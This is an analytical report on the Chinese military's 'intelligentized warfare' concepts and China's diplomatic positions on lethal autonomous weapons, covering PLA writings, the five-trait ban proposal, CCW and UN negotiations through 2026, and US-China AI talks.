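# China's "intelligentized warfare" doctrine and its diplomacy on military AI

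## What the PLA means by intelligentized warfare

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the Chinese military's term for war in which artificial intelligence shapes how forces sense, decide and strike. The military is modernizing for this kind of war while China's diplomats campaign at the United Nations for human control of weapons and, eventually, a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Analysts disagree about how far these two efforts contradict each other.

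The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which had about two million active personnel in 2019, answers to the Communist Party. Its high command is the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping heads. Under a reorganization that began in 2015, the Commission leads the military as a whole, five regional theater commands run operations, and the army, navy, air force and other services build the forces those commands use. *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), a government white paper from the State Council Information Office, describes this arrangement and is the usual starting point for discussions of intelligentized war.

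### Three overlapping stages

Chinese defense writing divides the PLA's modernization into mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes them as successive phases that often overlap.

In mechanization, tanks, warships and aircraft replaced infantry and cavalry as the core of an army. *China's Emerging National Defense Strategy* (You Ji, 2004) describes it as improving hardware platforms. Informatization connects those platforms through networks and makes information itself something to fight over. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) summarizes a 2013 PLA text that gives the example of a cyberattack paralyzing an enemy's chain of command. In intelligentization, software takes over part of the sensing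 and deciding. Drone swarms were an early Chinese experiment in this direction. *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare* (Yatsuzuka, 2019) records a swarm of 67 unmanned aircraft at the Zhuhai air show in 2016 and a test flight of 119 by a Chinese electronics company in 2017.

The phases overlap because the PLA began the later ones before it had finished the first. In its 2019 white paper, the government conceded that the PLA "has yet to complete the task of mechanization" and urgently needed better information systems, but it also called for faster development of an "intelligent military". Kania (2019) points out in *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* that running all three processes at once is hard but also offers a chance to leapfrog. Some senior officers hope to take that chance. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central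 Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors (quoted in Bresnick).

PLA authors disagree on whether the third phase is a new kind of war. In Iida's survey of the debate, Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University compare AI to gunpowder and the steam engine, each of which opened a new military age. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College call intelligentized war "the highest form of informatized warfare", an advanced version of what the PLA was already preparing for. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering takes a position between them, arguing that AI is a branch of information technology but might change war as much as nuclear weapons did, depending on how the technology develops. The disagreement matters because the PLA ties its strategy to its judgment of what form war has taken.

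### The official line

"Form of war" is a technical term in Chinese military writing. *China's New Military Strategy* (Fravel 2015) explains it as the way armies conduct war in a given period. According to the paper, two assessments led China to revise its military strategy in 2015, and one was that the form of war had changed. A white paper's new sentence on the form of war therefore deserves a close reading.

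In *China's National Defense in 2002* (2002), the government wrote that the form of war was "becoming increasingly information-oriented" and tasked the PLA with both mechanizing and applying information technology. The State Council Information Office's *China's Military Strategy* (2015) stated that the form of war was "accelerating its evolution to informationization" and that the PLA was to prepare for "winning informationized local wars". It described "smart" and unmanned weapons as a trend in equipment, not as a separate form of war.

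Four years later, the official English version of the 2019 white paper stated that "war is evolving in form towards informationized warfare ..." Kania's translation has the form of warfare "accelerating in its evolution towards informatized warfare", with "intelligentized" warfare on the horizon. Analysts tend to prefer the clumsier "intelligentized" because it keeps the Chinese suffix 化, which marks a process of change. "On the horizon" is a loose translation of 初现端倪, which means "showing its first signs". The military newspaper PLA Daily was still using the phrase in 2026. Its article *军规先于算法* ("Military rules come before algorithms") opens by describing intelligentized war as showing its first signs and warning that a technical lead does not turn into combat capability by itself.

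The 2019 paper lists AI first among the technologies whose military use "is gathering pace", but its passage on arms control does not mention AI or autonomous weapons. That passage covers the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and China's part in talks on cyberspace and outer space. It is only a few lines long, so the omission is weak evidence about policy. But it means the paper presents military AI to foreign readers only as a matter of competition.

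Xi had set this direction two years earlier, when he told the PLA in his report to the 2017 party congress to speed up the development of an intelligent military. According to Yatsuzuka, Chinese debate on the subject suddenly became active after that speech. The 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025) directed the military to "accelerate integrated development" of all three processes, in the wording Bresnick cites. In his report to the next party congress, in October 2022, Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities and for study of the laws that govern informatized and intelligent war.

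On 30 July 2026, shortly before the PLA's 99th anniversary, Xi returned to the theme at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua that the PLA should make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies", further develop its network information systems and "gradually build an intelligent military system". Much of this repeats language from 2022. Xi also made combat capability the test of modernization, which leaves open how much AI the PLA should adopt and in what roles. In nine years of such statements, the leadership has set a direction but has not publicly explained how an intelligentized force would fight.

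### What PLA authors expect AI to do

Officers and defense researchers have filled that space with thousands of articles. Their most common expectation is that AI will make combat faster. Military writers often describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the side that completes the loop faster acts on more recent information. Sheng, Liang and Song (2026), in *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasping how combat systems evolve toward intelligentization"), a PLA Daily article of 12 November, explain how AI would shorten this loop. They argue that the traditional tree-shaped command structure, in which reports go up and orders come down level by level, is too slow for the wars they foresee. They would have commanders write the rules of engagement, the limits of delegated authority and the rules of coordination in advance. A mass of "micro decision centers" would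 then sense, judge, decide and act within those rules.

In intelligentized warfare, people move from inside the loop, where they approve each step, to on the loop, where they supervise and can intervene. Sheng, Liang and Song add that people may eventually move outside the loop, though they still describe humans as designing the rules and making the final decisions. Other PLA authors are more cautious about ceding commanders' authority.

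They also expect combat systems to keep learning during a war. While a traditional force's capabilities are largely fixed when war begins, an intelligentized force would feed combat data back into its algorithms and test the updates in simulation during the fighting, so a longer war would favor the side that learned faster. The three authors lay out a path to this point in which the PLA first adds AI to existing structures, then rebuilds command and organization around AI, and finally has a system that adapts by itself. They give no dates for these phases.

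*Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* ("China's military confirms the leading role of artificial intelligence in future wars") (Sizov, 2026) describes two 2026 articles in *China Military Science*, a leading Chinese defense journal, on how AI could help commanders decide faster. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wants the PLA to collect huge amounts of battlefield data and turn it into a live picture of the fighting. Algorithms would then produce the best plans, and AI would automate decisions in real time. In the other, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology make a more modest proposal, in which algorithms would help commanders process information and draw up plans, but commanders would still make the decisions.

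Unmanned systems are the most visible part of the vision. In the journal articles that Bresnick reviewed, some authors expect drone swarms to improve an advanced military's ability to strike, and some expect autonomous machines to vastly reduce the number of people on the battlefield. Iida likewise finds that PLA publications describe machines fighting at the front while humans in the rear set strategy and direct campaigns. Sheng, Liang and Song also see swarms as one reason the PLA has no choice but to adopt AI, because a preplanned defense cannot cope with such unpredictable attacks and only AI can counter them.

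The PLA thinks of a modern enemy as a system of sensors, command posts, communication links and weapons. In the 2015 white paper, the government described the fighting it expected as "system-vs-system operations". An attacker does not have to destroy every launcher if it can cut the launchers off from their radar. Bresnick calls AI-enabled systems warfare a key operational concept for the PLA, and many of the writers covered in that review expect AI to speed up reconnaissance and make targeting more precise, which would help an attacker find and hit such links. A military that relies on AI is also vulnerable to this kind of attack. Sheng, Liang and Song warn that the failure of one node can spread through a network of autonomous decisions until the whole system collapses.

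Cognitive warfare is the contest over what an enemy's leaders, soldiers and public perceive and decide. According to Sizov, Zhu expects it to replace traditional physical combat as the core of advanced combat power, and wants the PLA to use AI to outdo an adversary in situational awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare. The idea goes back to at least 2019. Yatsuzuka reports that Wang Peng, then a vice chief of staff of the Eastern Theater Command, wrote that year of seizing "control of intelligence" (制智权) as a counterpart to control of the sea and the air.

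All of this is still aspiration, and PLA Daily regularly reports how far the troops are from achieving it. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to be first on the intelligentization track"), Zhang (2026) describes preparing for intelligentized war as both compulsory and a race, and warns that whoever falls even slightly behind will hardly get another chance to overtake. Yet Zhang says some units that already have the new equipment still plan the old way and use intelligent platforms as if they were fighting a mechanized war. Zhang adds that even advanced devices are only ornamental without shared data and trained people.

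### Whether this amounts to doctrine

English-language writers often call this body of ideas a doctrine, which in most armed forces means principles that the command has approved and that units train and fight by. Two kinds of PLA document come close to that. The first is the military strategic guideline, which Fravel explains is China's national military strategy and carries the authority of the Central Military Commission over all the PLA's preparations for combat. China had issued eight between 1949 and the 2015 revision. The second is the operational regulation (作战条令), which Kania treats as the PLA's nearest equivalent to doctrine. New military theories may eventually be incorporated into these regulations. China publishes neither kind of document in full.

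White papers reveal parts of the guideline, but they offer little evidence on whether it now calls for preparing for intelligentized war. The 2015 paper named the type of war to prepare for. In the 2019 paper, the government announced a guideline "for a new era", but the section on it names no type of war, informatized or intelligentized. Yatsuzuka thinks the new guideline was probably written with intelligentized war in mind, but grants that outsiders cannot know its details. Kania, writing about the same paper in the same year, expected only that the guideline might "someday" be revised in that direction.

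Bresnick says more bluntly that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare or on exactly how AI fits into them, and that the definitions in circulation are "purposefully vague". Nobody has produced a public document that refutes the first claim. The second includes a judgment about motive, and a simpler explanation for at least some of the vagueness is that the PLA's own theorists disagree about what the term covers. The PLA may also have more precise definitions in secret documents that foreigners do not see.

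In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) bases the opposite conclusion on a single book, the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*. Mayer reads it as a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized war the PLA's main model of future conflict. More than one PLA institution has published a book under that title. The Academy of Military Science, the PLA's think tank, published the 2013 edition that Iida cites. The 2020 edition is a textbook from the National Defense University, which teaches senior officers. In its 2019 white paper, the government ranked the two kinds of institution for military research, placing the Academy in the lead and the research arms of military schools as "supplements". The textbook is good evidence of what the PLA wants future generals to think about, but it is not an order from the Central Military Commission and does not bind commanders.

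Mayer's article is also short, and it quotes nothing from the book on intelligentization that lays down a rule. According to Mayer, the textbook presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions, not as a reason to delegate them. Six years later, Sheng, Liang and Song proposed nearly the reverse in the PLA's own newspaper, with their micro decision centers. This disagreement counts against the idea of a settled doctrine. It proves little alone, since officers everywhere publish ideas that depart from official teaching, but who makes decisions is one of the first questions a doctrine of AI warfare would have to settle.

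Bresnick's position is better supported if doctrine means approved rules for fighting. Intelligentization is an official goal and forecast, and PLA schools teach it. But the account of how it would work comes mostly from individual authors, and Bresnick, who reviewed 130 of their journal articles, makes no claim about how much influence they have. China's diplomatic positions are formal statements in the government's name. The regulations that would bind a PLA commander are secret, so anyone comparing China's diplomacy with its military thinking is comparing government policy with officers' essays.

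## What China proposes on military AI, and how it votes

China has made most of its formal proposals on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva. The CCW restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or hit soldiers and civilians alike. Members add to it through protocols, each of which covers one kind of weapon and binds only the states that join it. All 128 parties must agree to a decision. One country can therefore block an agreement, and any deal is likely to be weak, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

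Since 2017 the parties have used a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), broadly weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Despite its name, the group consists of national delegations, and it too works by consensus.

### China's papers since 2016

China backed a treaty early. Its position paper for the CCW's December 2016 review conference supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, modeled on the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. In April 2018 its delegation told the GGE it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. States would still have been free to develop and build them. The laser protocol similarly bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their production. It is still the usual example of a ban that came before the weapon reached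 the battlefield. By May 2026, 111 states had joined it, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* ("No agreement to open negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons").

For the next review conference, China widened the subject to military AI as a whole. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) proposed no ban on any weapon. The ministry asked countries, "especially major countries", to develop military AI prudently and to refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage". It said weapons "must be under human control", but asked only for "efforts" toward being able to halt a weapon partway through its mission. It wanted people to bear final responsibility, operators to receive training, and states to avoid using technologies before they were ready.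 It also called for limits on the military use of "AI data", a term it did not define. Read broadly, that demand is hard to reconcile with Major General Zhu's wish for the PLA to collect huge amounts of battlefield data.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would ban by treaty, and "acceptable" ones, which each state would regulate in its own way. Many other governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also favor some mixture of bans and regulation, and differ from China mainly in how much they would ban.

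In October 2025, Chinese diplomats qualified their country's position on the treaty, saying it should wait until conditions were mature. The following month, the government published an arms-control white paper that went further than its 2019 defense paper by treating military AI, along with outer space and cyberspace, as an emerging field that needs international rules.

The word "mature" specifies no date or test. In the 2022 paper, China called the definition of LAWS the key to negotiating any practical controls, which suggests it may want to settle that definition first.

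### The five-trait test

China first listed five traits in 2018 to describe lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in general. In 2022 it used them to define which of these weapons were unacceptable, and it proposed banning only systems "with all of the five characteristics".

Suppose a commander sends a swarm of armed drones into a set area. Software on the drones picks the targets and attacks them without human approval, but the commander can recall the swarm at any moment.

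| Trait | What China's 2022 paper requires | Does the swarm have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough lethal payload and the means to use it | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task" | Arguable |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to end the operation once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | No, if its software can tell targets apart |
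| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, if its software stays fixed |

Autonomy is the hardest trait to judge. Most people would call the swarm autonomous because nobody approves its individual attacks. But China's wording requires human control to be absent for the whole task, and a working recall link is a form of control even if the commander never uses it. The link also lets the commander end the operation, so the swarm clearly lacks the trait of being impossible to terminate. Its boundary and target-recognition software limit where and what it attacks, so it does not kill regardless of conditions. Even a swarm that learned in flight would have the evolution trait only if its new abilities went beyond what people expected.

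A weapon must have all five traits to fall under the ban, so the recall link alone exempts the swarm. The swarm would count as acceptable if it met China's conditions for that class. Acceptable weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy" but must always be under human control. People must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must respect the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Having a commander on the loop to supervise the swarm would meet the requirement of human control.

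If an enemy jams the radio link, the commander can no longer recall the drones, and the swarm stops meeting the conditions for an acceptable weapon. It still does not meet the test for a ban, because it distinguishes between targets and does not evolve. China's paper has no clear rule for weapons that are neither acceptable nor banned. China also described the paper's list of traits as open to additions. If a weapon must show every trait to be banned, each addition would narrow the ban. Some analysts accuse China of writing the definition to protect PLA programs.

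The GGE has since agreed on a much broader description. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, calls the text the group adopted in September 2026 a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. Under that text, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarizes it, a weapon counts as LAWS if it can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention and can cause death. The description excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing, but it would cover the swarm.

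China did not block this text, which could pass only by consensus. China gave up little by letting it pass, because the text describes LAWS without banning any. Under the text, states should keep such weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and ensure that people can deactivate them where feasible. A swarm that can be recalled and is confined to a set area could meet most of these requirements.

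The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose behavior nobody can predict and those that target people. Under the first ban, something close to China's evolution trait would be enough to prohibit a weapon, without requiring the other four traits. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the ICRC noted that the proposal had broad support but was not included in the GGE's final text.

### Beijing's reasons for building what it wants to regulate

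In the 2022 paper, China described LAWS as both "a tool to maintain national security" and a humanitarian concern, and asked states to balance the two. China bases its case for combining arms control with a military build-up on the claim that a country may arm itself for defense. The ministry wrote in 2021 that countries could develop advanced weapons and strengthen their "legitimate defense capabilities" as long as they never used military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. On this view, whether military AI is objectionable depends on a state's purpose in using it.

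China also argues against a broad ban on technical grounds. It says a weapon that is autonomous in only some steps of the combat loop will not necessarily kill indiscriminately, and a reconnaissance drone can fly itself without raising any humanitarian problem. China therefore argues that a general prohibition would weaken countries' lawful defenses and could restrict peaceful uses of the technology. It added that military AI ought to reduce casualties among soldiers, protect civilians and prevent unintended conflicts from escalating. Before the 2026 Review Conference, the United States similarly told the other parties that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians.

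The technical argument is sound but limited. Few of the states that want a treaty would ban every autonomous function, and the ICRC would restrict most autonomous weapons rather than ban them. But the argument supports regulating the weapons that fall outside a ban, and does little to justify limiting the ban to weapons that have all five traits.

The appeal to defense is harder to assess because the same drones can repel a landing or support one. Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory and could describe an attack on the island as defensive. A rule based on purpose would restrain China only when China accepted that its purpose was aggressive.

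Beijing also presents its proposals as a way to prevent an arms race. Both papers call for "self-restraint" in research and development, but neither proposes limits on numbers or a way for states to check on one another, such as inspections. China did suggest that states exchange case studies and hold workshops on reducing risks. The 2021 paper also opposes "man-made barriers" in science and technology, the kind of language Chinese officials use against American export controls. China would benefit if both requests succeeded, because its rivals would hold back while its own access to technology improved. That does not make the requests insincere, and other governments also propose rules that suit them.

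### Summits, leaders' statements and UN votes

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produce non-binding declarations. China endorsed the first, a general "call to action" adopted in The Hague in 2023. It declined to endorse the more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, which about 60 countries supported. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, but China and the United States did not.

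The Seoul blueprint called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months after China declined to endorse it, Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima, and the two leaders affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the White House, they also saw a need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase also found in China's 2021 position paper. The Lima commitment is narrower than the one in Seoul because it covers only the decision itself, while the blueprint covered every action critical to informing or carrying out that decision, which could extend to early-warning systems. Neither commitment applies to conventional weapons such as drone swarms.

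Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, the two governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. These measures give the two governments ways to talk but set no limits on weapons.

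A possible limit came up at the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The following day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, first quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, which would seem to cover every strike. Later in the interview he said the agreement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A commander could comply with this second version by ordering an offensive and leaving software to choose each target.

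China's published account is vaguer still. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military uses of AI, and it presents the line as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. For now, the claim that China accepted a military commitment in Shenzhen depends on Bessent's account. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

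At the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority, China has neither supported nor opposed the push for a treaty. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, adopted a draft resolution urging the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument on LAWS. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. China abstained, as it had on the Assembly's LAWS resolution in 2025.

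The abstention fits China's position that a treaty should wait, since the draft called for negotiations now. China's preference for working through the CCW is a weaker explanation, because the draft called on the CCW's own members to negotiate. By abstaining, China avoided openly opposing the draft alongside Russia and the United States, but it also withheld support from the 163 countries that wanted to start negotiations.

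### The 2026 Review Conference

Less than three weeks later, on 16 November, the CCW's parties opened their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a new protocol within a year. A proposal with wider support set a deadline of 2028. The United States proposed a non-binding document instead, with a first version due by the end of 2029.

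According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority backed the 2028 proposal at first. By Thursday evening, however, all its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. During the final night, its supporters gave up the word "protocol" in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

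The parties gave the GGE two years to write the instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group is to set out how the laws of war apply to LAWS and how states should carry them out. In its report to the parties' 2028 meeting, it must recommend a legal form for the text, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. The GGE's previous task was only to prepare elements of a possible instrument. The group will meet for ten days a year, and its 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September.

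China does not appear among the main obstacles in accounts of the conference. In The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), Reuters named the United States, Russia and Israel as examples of arms producers opposed to binding rules. The article blames only Russia and the United States, although Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty and has good reason to identify those who block one.

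The most direct description of China's stance is in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. It lists China among the states that expressed "support or willingness for a new protocol", along with Iran and a number of European and NATO members. It also lists Britain, France and Germany, all NATO members, among the countries that resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. The first group is loosely defined, so "willingness" may include governments that would accept a protocol but did not want to press for one.

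This is probably where China stood. It has supported a protocol in principle since 2016, but three weeks earlier it had declined to vote for immediate negotiations. It is unclear from the reports whether China backed the 2028 deadline or would have accepted prohibitions wider than its own five-trait ban. Because Russia objected, the conference did not reach the point where China had to choose.

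## The case that China's proposals leave the PLA free

Critics of China's diplomacy argue that the PLA would have given up almost nothing even if the Geneva conference had adopted a ban on China's terms. Some also say that Beijing intended this, which is much harder to prove.

### What the definition lets through

Elsa Kania, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the argument in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), four days after China's April 2018 call for a ban. She compared China's five traits with the 2011 entry for "artificial intelligence weapon" in the PLA's dictionary of military terms. The entry defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The definition does not depend on whether people can stop the weapon or whether it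 learns.

The two definitions hardly overlap, because the dictionary requires a weapon to distinguish enemy targets, while the diplomats' test requires it to kill regardless of target. An AI weapon that worked as the PLA intended would therefore fall outside China's proposed ban. Kania warned that such a ban could be merely symbolic while "implicitly legitimizing" autonomous weapons that lacked any one of the test's traits.

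However, the PLA's dictionary entry describes a whole class of equipment, and few governments want a treaty that bans all of it. Kania also acknowledged that PLA thinking had changed since 2011. The contrast between the entry and China's five traits was more significant in 2018, when China used the traits to describe LAWS in general, than it has been since 2022, when China began using them to identify the worst cases.

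Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum criticizes the later version in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at the US military academy. Mako argues that requiring all five traits at once exempts a wide range of autonomous weapons, many of which China is developing. Mako names no programs, but Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, a study for the Brookings Institution, quotes a designer at a large state-owned missile maker on a possible example. The designer said commanders would be able to control future cruise missiles in real time or use them in "a fire-and-forget mode". A missile in that mode would be lethal, arguably free of human control and perhaps impossible to call off. Even if it also kept learning in flight, which Kania thinks later missiles might do, China's ban would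 not apply unless it also killed indiscriminately.

Because of that requirement, the ban would change very little. The law of war already obliges attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and Kania points out that a weapon with China's "indiscriminate effect" would inherently violate that rule. Any weapon that met the whole test would therefore already be unlawful. Kania adds that no military seems to want a weapon its operators can never shut off, and that an enemy could corrupt one that learns during combat.

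A treaty could still spell out the illegality, require governments to write the ban into national law and, if it covered development, stop a program before anyone used the weapon. China's 2018 proposal covered only use, so it lacked the last of these benefits.

The other half of the 2022 proposal, human control over the weapons outside the ban, has more substance. But Mako worries that when a weapon operates mostly on its own, under what China calls "appropriate" human involvement, it becomes harder to say which commander is responsible for an unlawful strike. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires China to review the legality of new weapons. According to Mako, China reveals very little about those reviews, and other major powers are similarly secretive.

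China says a treaty must wait, which Mako interprets as a demand that states first agree on the definition and scope of the rules. The CCW's consensus rule lets China withhold that agreement indefinitely. But in September 2026, China let the GGE adopt a description of LAWS far broader than its own. If China had mainly wanted to stall over definitions, this was an obvious opportunity.

### Weapons asked for, shown and fielded

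On 13 April 2018, the day China's delegation called for a ban, the Chinese air force released details of an upcoming contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, which was also meant to explore new ideas for fighting with them. Kania took the timing as a sign that China's diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons.

The contest did not break the terms of the proposal, which would have let states develop any weapons they liked. There is also no sign that the air force chose the date with Geneva in mind. Such a contest takes time to prepare, and the two announcements may have coincided by chance. The episode is good evidence that China's diplomacy was not limiting its weapons research, but it does little to show that China planned to deceive.

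The later record is longer, but much of it concerns weapons that China has displayed or requested rather than weapons in service. By 2020 the PLA air force was flying two armed drones with limited autonomy, the GJ-1 and its successor, the GJ-2. The GJ-1's designer said it could land by itself when it met unexpected conditions. The navy had used an underwater glider in exercises in the South China Sea. Neither example involves a machine choosing whom to kill. Kania found "no direct evidence" that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully matched its own dictionary's definition, though several systems came close in capability. Kania also cautioned that nobody can tell from a drone's appearance how much of its flying is remote-controlled.

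At a defense exhibition in September 2018, a Chinese state shipbuilder also presented the JARI, an unmanned vessel reportedly designed for the Chinese navy and for export as a warship. At the Victory Day parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous jets meant to fly alongside piloted aircraft. In the Foreign Affairs article *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul interpret the parade as a message about how the PLA intends to fight. But they acknowledge that Chinese state media may oversell such systems, and Kania had earlier warned that some disclosures could be deliberate misdirection, so a parade is a poor guide to what works.

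Arms exports are more awkward for China's diplomats. In October 2019 a Chinese delegation told the UN General Assembly that a treaty was needed "to prevent automated killing by machines". The next month the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese arms makers were supplying Middle Eastern customers with drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", even for targeted strikes. Kania thinks Esper probably meant the company Ziyan. Advertising is weak evidence of what a drone can do, especially when a rival's defense secretary repeats it. But it suggests that a Chinese company was promoting its drones as capable of the automated killing that Chinese diplomats wanted to prevent.

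The most detailed evidence on recent programs comes from the PLA's own requests for proposals. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to find, identify and track ships, submarines, satellites and land targets. It also sought technology to help missiles distinguish their targets from background clutter, and a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

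In Foreign Affairs, the same three authors conclude that the PLA "is delivering", citing its development of drone swarms that can identify and track an enemy and coordinate attacks. Their study supports a more modest claim, because the requests show what the PLA wanted to buy, not what it received. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. Other researchers cannot easily check the requests, which are no longer online and are not cited individually in the study. The study also leaves most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later reports, although these are the most directly relevant to LAWS. The Foreign Affairs article itself cautions that to field such systems, the PLA must still train operators, keep its drones from destroying one another and find military data, which it largely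 lacks because it has not had enough combat experience.

The requests also complicate the argument about loopholes. Most of the targeting software the PLA asked for would find and follow targets, leaving a person or another system to carry out the attack. By itself, such software would not count as LAWS even under the GGE's broad description, so the PLA could go on buying it under a far stricter ban than the one China proposes.

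### The talks the PLA declined

Gregory Allen used to direct strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (2022), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he revealed that the Pentagon had twice asked the PLA to discuss reducing the risks of AI. Both times, the PLA refused to allow the subject on the agenda.

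Allen mainly feared an accidental war, in which an AI early-warning system wrongly reported an American attack and China struck in the belief that it was retaliating. Prominent Chinese figures had publicly called for talks on AI, including Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, in the New York Times in 2020. Allen concluded that China was winning praise for proposing dialogue without accepting the burdens of taking part.

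In Allen's view, China's statements at the UN could not make up for this because the foreign ministry has limited authority to speak for the PLA. The ministry is part of the government, while the PLA belongs to the Communist Party, and Xi is their only common superior. Even when the ministry promises human control of weapons, foreigners do not know what the PLA has been told to do.

Allen worked at the Pentagon when it made the requests and was well placed to know about them. But the US government had not publicly acknowledged the refusals when Allen wrote the commentary, which gives neither their dates nor the PLA's reasons. The PLA may have been hiding its plans. Or it may have expected the Americans to learn more from such talks than it would, or been unwilling to add a subject when relations were poor.

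Since then, the two governments have begun to talk about AI, though mostly through civilians. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China's commerce ministry later described the first session as part of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*). Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng did the preparatory work for September's agreement on an incident channel. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. They come with no enforcement or verification.

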